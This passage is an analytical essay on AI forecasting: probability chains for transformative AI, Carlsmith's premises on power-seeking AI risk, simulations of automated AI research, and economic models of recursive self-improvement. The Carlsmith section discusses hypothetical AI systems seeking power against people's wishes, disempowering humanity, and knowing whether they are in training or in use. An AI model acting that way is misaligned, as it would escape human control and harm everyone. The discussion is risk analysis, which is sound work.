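The product is 0.4%. The top five steps multiply to 1.1% and the bottom five to 38%. So even without wars, pandemics, depressions or regulators, the chance of transformative AGI would be only about 1% on these figures.

Raising any factor in a product by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, so in that sense all ten steps matter equally, but some have more room to rise than others. Setting the probability that no depression interferes to 100% raises the total only from 0.40% to 0.42%. Doing the same for low running costs raises it to 2.5%, the largest increase possible from changing a single step. For the total to reach 10%, the geometric mean of the ten probabilities would have to be 79% instead of 58%.

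The main objection is that the steps overlap too much. In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a commenter asked what the 60% for algorithms covered. The case for that figure drew on the many ways complicated projects go wrong, but later steps lowered the estimate again for similar failures, such as algorithms that work but take too long. If these failures overlap, the chain counts some doubts twice.

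Success at the early steps may also raise the chances of the later ones, because very capable AI could design robots, chip factories and power stations. This is the multiple-stage fallacy objection again, and the authors' side replied to it in the same discussion. If the first AGI needs an enormous amount of computing power, we can't count on it to help build the power stations it will run on, only on its predecessors, such as better narrow AI or human-level AI that is still expensive. The authors had tried to allow for those predecessors, and did not expect them to cause an explosion of productivity in physical construction.

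The reply is logically correct, since the chain rule conditions each step only on the steps before it. But the paper's estimates may still not allow enough for those earlier steps. To test this, imagine a fast world, in which expensive AI speeds up everything else and each of the five technical steps has a 90% chance. All five then succeed 59% of the time. The paper's estimates give all five together only a 1.1% chance, so they imply that the fast world's probability is at most about 1.8%. Someone who puts it at 10% must reject at least one of the paper's ten figures, however reasonable each looks by itself.

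The other common complaint about long chains, that they ignore alternative routes, has less force here because most of the technical steps follow from the contest's definition. An AI that costs more than a person or can't do physical work doesn't meet that definition, however people build it.

By December 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of AI research, so the probability of the algorithms step should now be far higher than 60%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that AI was already much better at such research, and improving faster, than he had realized. The learning step is harder to judge. Developers train a leading system in months, on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo still named learning on the job and learning from little data as plausible limits of current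 methods.

Cost has become less of an obstacle for at least one kind of work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the programming agent Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, so its customers presumably find it worth the price. That doesn't show that AI is cheap at nearly all valuable tasks. The robots and the huge growth in chips and electricity are still to come, and the derailment steps run until 2043, so they can't have been settled yet.

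Events have most clearly overtaken the first two steps, but those steps were not the main reason the total was low. Treating both as certain raises it from 0.4% to 1.7%, which is above the "less than 1%" in the title but still very low. Treating the cost step as certain too raises it to 10%.

The 0.4% is also not an estimate of the chance of a singularity by 2043, so quoting it as evidence against one is a mistake. A laboratory with AIs that did brilliant research at enormous expense, and with no robots, would fail the contest's test but could be in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Without the steps for cost, robots and mass production, the paper's remaining probabilities multiply to about 9%, before adding a step for machines improving machines, which the paper doesn't include.

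### Six premises about catastrophe by 2070

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) addresses a different question from the other two chains. Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote the report in 2021 to estimate the chance that AI systems would seek power against people's wishes and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He put less emphasis than some earlier writers on recursive self-improvement and sudden gains in ability. His chain is useful here because many other people have put their own numbers into it.

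The systems in question have three properties. They plan, they understand their strategic situation, and they have advanced capability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the last of these as outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer significant power today, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith's premises, again each conditional on the ones above, were:

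| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, with very damaging results | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
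| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to 5.1%. A year later, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

Making either of the two 40% premises certain would raise the total the most, to 13%. Progress since 2021 bears mainly on the first two premises in the chain. Treating both of those as certain gives a total of 9.9%, so anyone who puts the risk much above 10% must also disagree with Carlsmith about how AI systems will behave or how well people will control them.

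The number of premises is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* has a separate entry, which Carlsmith's chain lacks, for the claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. If Carlsmith had added this premise and given it a cautious 80%, his final probability would have dropped by a fifth.

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects their probabilities and main objections. The philosopher David Thorstad put the total at 0.00002%, the AI researcher Neel Nanda at 9%, and Kokotajlo at 65%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, put it at 77% or more. Multiplying six probabilities compounds the disagreement about each step, so an average of 96% a step against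 8% is enough to make the highest total nearly four million times the lowest.

These reviewers weren't a random sample of anything, so their average would mean little. The spread is more informative, because it allows us to find where two people part ways. Carlsmith's report also has a version with three steps, and Soares gave figures for those:

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
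| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| The unsafe ones people deploy cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

The first step, about when powerful AI will arrive, accounts for hardly any of the gap, though arguments about AI risk often focus on it. The last step accounts for more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, where ratios add up. If Soares and Carlsmith had agreed about the date, their estimates would still have differed by more than a factor of ten.

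Soares also objected to the form of the argument. In Carlsmith's chain, six things have to happen before there is a catastrophe, and a reader can lower the probability a little at each step. Soares argued instead that several things have to go right for us to survive. Somebody has to solve the technical problem, the organization that has the solution has to use it properly, and the rest of the world has to be in a state where that helps. Failure at any one of these is enough for disaster. He suspected that even his own 77% was too low, partly because he had calculated it by multiplying the probabilities of steps toward catastrophe.

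Suppose a reader lists four things that survival requires and gives each an 80% chance, which sounds fairly hopeful. Multiplied together, they give a 41% chance of survival and a 59% chance of catastrophe. The same reader might find nothing to object to in Carlsmith's six premises and conclude that the chance of catastrophe is 5%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the two conclusions contradict each other.

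Carlsmith's three-step version gives nearly the same total as his six-step one, so the low figure doesn't come just from having many steps. This is a fair answer to the complaint about length, but not to the one about direction, because both versions count steps toward catastrophe. Another reviewer noted that the report is framed around avoiding catastrophe, when the goal should be to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that reaches 2070 with dangerous systems barely under control counts toward Carlsmith's 95%, though few people would call it safe. It is probably best to write a chain in each direction and investigate the difference, as Ines did.

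### A simulation in three stages

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, later used a simulation to forecast AI. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario, backed by forecasts, that describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later.

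*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the first link, an estimate of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. It assumed no large-scale catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption of supplies, or in Chalmers's terms, no defeaters. One of its methods started from the *time horizons* measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time people take to do the task. If the horizon keeps doubling, it must eventually reach whatever length corresponds to a superhuman coder.

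The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, took this model apart in 2025 and found the worst trouble in one of its curves. The horizon began at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So the curve reaches infinity after 45 months. (Yudkowsky's 1996 speed explosion was a series of the same kind.) The sum includes neither the starting horizon nor the level a superhuman coder needs. Even if a forecaster required a horizon of a trillion years, the curve would reach it within 45 months. When another critic started the simulation at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median arrival date for the superhuman coder moved only to 2035.

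A curve that goes to infinity might be an acceptable approximation over a short period, but titotal thought the arguments for this one were weak, and noticed that the 10% had no uncertainty attached although it largely determined the date. The group had given this curve roughly 40% of the weight in that method. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and dropped one supporting argument. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argued more generally that the group had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that intuition plus a model was better than intuition alone.

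That defence holds for models in general but not for this one. A model is useful when its answer depends on measurements. If dividing the main measurement by 60 billion barely changes the predicted date, the date comes from the shape of the curve.

In December 2025 the group replaced it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* has three stages:

1. *Automated coding.* This stage ends with an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. It still relies on the METR trend, but allows for slower growth in computing power and labour, and for the help AI gives to its own developers.
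2. *Automated research judgement.* The authors call this "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete.
3. *Rapid improvement.* AI now does all the research on AI software. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends mainly on whether research judgement improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

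The endpoint is superintelligence, which the authors define as an AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse is much more demanding. The simulation runs the whole history many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. In some runs, superintelligence follows the superhuman researcher within months. In others, the intelligence explosion stalls until more computing power is available.

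With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding. He moved it to mid-2032 by hand, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He also gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within three years, up from the model's 43%.

There is a 50% chance of automated coding by mid-2032 and a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years after that. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of both, assuming that the speed of what follows doesn't depend on whether automated coding arrives early. Without that assumption, the Fréchet bounds allow anything from 10% to 50%. A simulation builds in this kind of dependence, which caused so much argument about the ten-step list, because each run uses one set of values throughout. If AI picks up research judgement quickly in a particular run, that helps in both of the later stages.

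The simulation can't supply its own input values. The modelers say that only some come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. In April 2026, Kokotajlo changed two of them. He cut the doubling time of the METR horizon from 5.5 months to 4 because of new measurements. He also lowered the horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If ten doublings had remained, the first change would cut the wait from 55 months to 40, and the second would remove about 1.6 doublings, or another six months. In this example, most of the reduction comes from measurement, but a good part comes from Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6.

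### How far the forecasts moved

The milestones in these forecasts vary, so the dates aren't strictly comparable, but the overall movement is clear:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Model with Lifland's settings: December 2028; Lifland himself: 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coding | Model with Lifland's settings: late 2030; Lifland himself: mid-2032 |
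| April 2026 | Automated coding | Lifland: mid-2030; Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the update's authors: likely in 2027 |

The December 2025 revision added roughly three to five years to the model's date for full coding automation. It attributed the change mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up its own development, and less to new evidence. In response to METR's finding of a large AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In eleven months, Lifland had gone from expecting automated coding in 2032 to expecting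 automated research, which is harder, in 2027.

The output of such a model deserves less confidence than its dates suggest. If rethinking one part of the model moves the answer by three to five years, then uncertainty about how to build the model is at least that large, and the spread of results from any single version does not include it.

The size of the surprise in November also counts against the model. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up as large as the one Lifland and colleagues inferred had under a 4% chance even in the model's most aggressive version. Suppose someone had been 80% confident in that version, and thought such a speed-up had a 30% chance if that version was wrong. Their confidence should fall to about 35%, or less far if they doubt the measurement, for which METR gave a wide range. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

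They also kept using the model but selected only the simulated histories that matched the speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Discarding histories that events have contradicted is sensible, but the remaining runs were very unlikely under the model and may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. Adding a second condition, a smaller speed-up in May 2026, made the predictions slower again. The group's simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. Since these don't depend on the full model, their rough agreement supports the new forecast better than the February date does.

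Others drew more cautious conclusions from the same evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and worried that some people were overreacting. Davidson became much more confident that AI research would soon be fully automated, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Evidence for the first two stages of a chain need not support the third equally.

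*AI 2027* has held up better than many people expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. This doesn't show that the scenario was right or its critics wrong, because no superhuman researcher exists yet and a forecast can come close to the right date using a bad curve. The critic titotal showed that the curve gave no good reason to believe the date, and this remains true whatever happens in 2027.

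Parts of the group's forecasts have been more stable than its medians. In December 2025, Lifland's hand-adjusted range for automated coding gave a 10% chance before mid-2027 and a 10% chance after 2085. That range barely includes the outcome he now expects, though it is so wide that it looks useless. Every version since 2025 has implied a serious chance of automated coding within ten years. A plan that relied only on that chance could have stayed the same through all the revisions, while one that depended on the difference between 2028 and 2032 would have had to change about twice a year. Mowshowitz similarly advises against plans that fail if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and plans that fail if it doesn't.

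### What each format shows and hides

The great advantage of the two lists is that an outsider can find something to dispute in five minutes. When Soares put his numbers next to Carlsmith's, it was obvious where they disagreed. By contrast, titotal had to read a simulation's code to find out that one curve determined the date.

However, a list of steps with a deadline doesn't distinguish a step that happens late from one that never happens. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave low running costs a 16% chance by their deadline, and the other 84% covered both "in 2044" and "never". A simulation produces a range of dates, so the reader can see how much of the doubt is only about delay.

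The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out wars, bans and depressions, which make up half of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 38% chance of avoiding every derailment over 20 years, which works out to a risk of just under 5% a year. Including that risk would barely change a forecast for the end of 2027, but it would cut the probability in a forecast for the 2040s by more than half.

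Each format also needs its own test. For a list, the test is to imagine a world in which one cause makes all the steps easy, and to calculate the highest probability the figures allow for that world. For a simulation, it is to enter an obviously absurd starting value and see whether the predicted date changes.

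## Testing the key step: whether AI progress can feed on itself

Good's argument works only if the gains don't shrink from one generation of machines to the next. Philosophers debated this step for years with hardly any data, but economists have recently turned it into a condition that people can begin to measure.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers rests his amplification premise on the proportionality thesis, which holds that when designers become more intelligent, their ability to design intelligent systems always rises at least in proportion. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. But if returns diminish so that the gain halves each generation (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the machines never get more than about 21% above the starting point.

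The word "always" makes the thesis stronger than it needs to be. Chalmers points out that it needs to hold for only one class of machines, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also accepts that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence. If it works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, such as a logarithmic one. The phrase "10% more intelligent" therefore means little until someone has chosen a scale and shown that it fits the ordinary meaning of intelligence.

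Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and answers it with an example. He suggests that Alan Turing's advantage in design capacity over an average human was relatively small, but that it enabled him to design a computer when the average human would have designed nothing important. A 10% increase in intelligence might therefore lead to an increase of well over 10% in the next generation.

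Thorstad, whose estimate was the lowest among Carlsmith's reviewers, objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is only one data point. It also comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. A sceptic can accept that the thesis held for Turing and still deny that it will hold through a long series of self-improving machines.

Thorstad adds that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. Restricting the example to design capacity doesn't fix it, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Turing's achievement also suggests that his design capacity was far above average, not slightly above it.

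These objections seem right. The example makes the thesis imaginable but gives no evidence about the trend. Chalmers's fallback is that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion. That may be true, but it is a weaker conclusion than the one his premise was meant to support.

### Bostrom's ratio

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom split the problem in two. As Thorstad presents it, the formula is

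rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Let *I* be the machine's intelligence, and suppose the machine does all the design work, so that optimization power is proportional to *I*. There are then three simple cases:

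- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year.
- If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Intelligence rises by the same percentage each year, so every doubling takes equally long.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite period.

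Bostrom's own example is of the hyperbolic kind. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad quotes these figures without the working, but they fit a model in which people keep contributing a constant effort, equal to the machine's own at the start and enough by itself to double its intelligence every 18 months. The time in months for intelligence to reach *I* times its starting level is then

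*t* = 18 × log₂(2*I* / (1 + *I*))

Here is how that compares with exponential growth that begins with the same 7.5-month doubling:

| Intelligence, compared with the start | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 4 times | 12.2 months | 15 months |
| 8 times | 14.9 months | 22.5 months |
| 16 times | 16.4 months | 30 months |
| 1,000 times | just under 18 months | 75 months |

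The two would be hard to tell apart in the first year with any realistic measurement. Anyone who infers an explosion from fast growth has therefore assumed the answer to the main question, how recalcitrance changes. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

To argue that recalcitrance would fall, Bostrom asks readers to suppose that a system's capacity has been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says is roughly in line with Moore's law combined with software advances. If constant effort keeps producing doublings, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/*I*. Thorstad answers that the effort wasn't constant. The research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Intelligence also didn't double every time the number of transistors did. This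 is a strong objection to the hyperbolic model, because the model's most important assumption came from a misreading of the record.

Bostrom also gives five more specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but over-interpreted:

- Once engineers have emulated one brain, they could quickly simplify the emulation or copy other brains.
- A system that has learned from a small database could learn from the whole Library of Congress.
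- Its owners could run it on more or faster hardware.

Each would improve the system, but Thorstad sees no reason to think the gains would be rapid, powerful and sustained enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that improvements to emulations may soon bring diminishing returns. The other two reasons are that a single clever software insight might be enough, and that a machine might pass a threshold of general reasoning and then improve itself rapidly. Thorstad thinks these merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

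The Library of Congress example has held up better than this criticism suggests, since developers did make AI far more capable by training it on far more text. But they also had to use far more computing power, so their success is poor evidence that recalcitrance was low.

### Four objections to sustained growth

Apart from arguing that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, Thorstad gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

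**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, so the rest are harder to catch. In the United States, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove the problem, because the machines would also have to find the harder ideas that remain.

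A single slow step can limit how fast AI improves itself. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time can be sped up but the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. A self-improving AI might speed up its programming enormously and still be limited by the pace of mines, factories and power stations.

Computer hardware faces physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if they use too much power. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars.

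**Performance grows more slowly than computing power.** Researchers found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

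Thorstad presents these obstacles as reasons to expect that rapid growth, if it starts, won't last through many orders of magnitude, not as proof that a singularity is impossible. World population, for example, grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. It is now expected to level off at around 11 billion.

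### When ideas get harder but come faster

The first objection is the most important because it seems to refute the proportionality thesis directly. But a commenter under *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, pointed out that progress can speed up even as research gets harder, as long as AI's research output grows faster than the difficulty.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which AI does all research on AI software and the amount of hardware is fixed. At first the hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers.

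Suppose each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The number of researchers doubles each time, but the number of papers needed triples, so progress keeps slowing.

Now suppose that each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the second doubling takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. Mathematically, efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. The dividing line is exactly twice as many papers each time, in which case every doubling of efficiency takes two months and growth is exponential.

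To assess whether AI progress can feed on itself, Eth and Davidson use a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

In Thorstad's best example, computer chips, research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or about four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period. That is about five doublings for each doubling of research effort, even though each was harder than the last. (Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of five to seven for hardware, but warn that they may be too high.) So even an eighteenfold fall in research productivity can't settle whether progress can feed on itself, because one also has to know how much extra research each improvement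 makes possible. The example doesn't prove that hardware could have improved itself explosively, since chips weren't doing the research and much of the money went on equipment and experiments.

For software, the estimates of *r* vary widely. The first five below come from Epoch AI, a research group, and the last is Eth and Davidson's own rough calculation:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
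| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson trust the image recognition figure most, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. They adjust for gains that these studies don't measure, such as new abilities and better ways of using a finished system, and get 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had increasing computing power for their experiments, whereas the scenario keeps it fixed. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming full automation, fixed hardware and no social obstacles.

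The adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to move the result from one side of 1 to the other. The analysis is therefore a good reply to the claim that diminishing returns rule out an explosion, but it is not good evidence that one will happen. It does strengthen the amplification premise, which in 2010 was supported only by the claim that amplification was possible and is now supported by extrapolation from several fields that have something in common with AI research.

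### Replies to the other objections

Eth and Davidson's scenario avoids the delays of building chip factories because all the progress is in software. Its bottlenecks are instead the computing power available for experiments and the time it takes to train each new system.

They argue that better software also lets researchers run experiments with less computing power, and that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems that had used less than a thousandth as much computing power. But if useful experiments have to keep up with the size of the best systems, these savings in computing power may not help much. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four leading AI companies to estimate how well extra research labour can substitute for computing power,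 but its two models produce conflicting results.

Training time is a problem because even brilliant researchers must wait for a new system to finish training. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into eight months. The systems themselves would improve more slowly, because the part of each gain used to shorten training can't also be used to make the next system better.

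*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the condition stricter. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for one trip round the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, a possibility that has been neglected. If a new generation of AI arrived every two months, with the first bringing a twofold improvement, the next fourfold, the next eightfold and so on, the total improvement after a year would be about two millionfold, but it would be finite at every date. A fixed generation time would therefore rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but not necessarily in the core sense.

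Nobody in this debate denies that physical limits exist, but people disagree about how far away they are. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up, and that the largest AI training runs used close to 10²⁶ by early 2025. If a brain can learn that efficiently, AI training efficiency should be able to improve at least a hundredfold before reaching any limit. However, the brain estimate could be badly wrong, and a hundredfold gain in efficiency is not the same as a hundredfold gain in intelligence. Davidson and Houlden's later model of the same scenario treats the distance to the limits of software as a separate quantity.

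The objection about lagging performance depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invites advocates to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential gains, and the length of task that AI can complete is now such a measure. It was doubling every four months by the estimate Kokotajlo used in April 2026, while the computing power used in training has doubled about every six months since 2010. On that measure, performance has kept up with computing power, although better algorithms account for some of the gain.

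Nobody knows whether an AI that can complete tasks twice as long is twice as intelligent, but the feedback loop depends instead on how much an improvement in AI helps to produce the next one. People can investigate this without agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

### The elasticity condition

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) does this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. If 1% more fertilizer produces 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3.

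Their basic model is about algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a system to a given level. Today's efficiency affects the rate of further improvement in two ways. First, past discoveries can directly make new ones easier, by providing tools and ideas, or harder, by using up the easy ones. Second, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities along this AI loop gives its strength.

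Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in human labour or computing power, if

direct effect + (effect of AI capabilities on improvements × effect of efficiency on capabilities) > 1

Here are two cases with invented numbers:

| Elasticity | Fading | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of efficiency on improvements | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Effect of AI capabilities on improvements | 0.5 | 0.9 |
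| Effect of efficiency on AI capabilities | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12 |

In the fading case, a 1% rise in efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, which adds 0.4% to the flow of improvements. The direct effect adds another 0.4%, for a total of 0.8%. But efficiency is now 1% higher, so the flow would have to rise by 1% to maintain the same percentage growth. Growth therefore slows down. In the accelerating case, the flow rises by 1.12%, so growth speeds up.

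Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year in both cases. In the fading case, each later doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take 20 years. In the accelerating case, each takes about 8% less time, and ten doublings take seven years. With a total of exactly 1, they would take ten years. If the elasticities in the accelerating case never changed, efficiency would become infinite after about twelve and a half years. Even so, for the first few years after crossing the threshold, people might disagree about whether progress had sped up.

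This condition also clears up the dispute about Turing. Chalmers's argument requires the total to stay at 1 or above for many generations, but the Turing example suggests at most that part of it was once high. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and chips bears mainly on the direct effect, which Cunningham and colleagues agree is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Neither the example nor the evidence shows how strong the AI loop is.

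### Full automation, acceleration and explosion

Cunningham and colleagues separate three things that Good's argument runs together:

- *Automatability* means that AI can do AI research by itself at least as well as human researchers, for the same cost.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.
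- *An intelligence explosion*, in their strict sense, means that AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which AI does all the research and software at first doubles in a month, but *r* is only 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, and anyone living through it could easily mistake it for an explosion. They could tell the difference by checking whether the doublings were getting shorter or longer.

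Acceleration doesn't guarantee an explosion either, because the elasticities can fall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of the work than others, which could cause temporary growth spurts. Suppose the cost of training a system is split evenly between two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves, so efficiency doubles and then stops rising until somebody improves the other process. This is the same bottleneck Thorstad describes, except that in this model progress may accelerate for a while before reaching it.

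The total gain from a spurt of progress seems more important than how long it lasts. In the discussion under *Summary*, one commenter thought a few days of explosion could be enough for a singularity. Another replied that growth must be sustained, or the result will be like the growth of world population, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. But a spurt that took AI far beyond human ability in a week would be a singularity in the core sense even if progress then stopped, though merely halving the cost of training would not be enough.

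### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even a lasting acceleration might be limited to the skills AI research requires. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop. An AI could become very good at making training cheaper without getting much better at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

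This is a measurable version of what Chalmers had already called a correlation obstacle. He worried that programming ability might amplify itself without improving the ability to solve scientific or social problems. He suspected that enough abilities would improve together to make any explosion interesting, but he considered the question open.

Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them. In the accelerating case above, the total was 1.12. If each 1% rise in efficiency also weakens the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities by 0.2%, perhaps because data about messy real-world tasks is scarce, the total for broad capabilities is 1.12 − 0.2 = 0.92. Because this is below 1, their growth slows down even though algorithms improve faster and faster.

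Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, probably favouring tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. They expect the boundary to be blurry, because an AI working only on benchmarks might discover, for example, a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything. Still, breakthroughs in mathematics are weaker evidence for a general singularity than they may appear, since mathematics is one of the first places a narrow acceleration would show up.

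### The 15% threshold

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of AI capabilities on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capabilities > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points to a system's score, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. On their scale, this makes the last term about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

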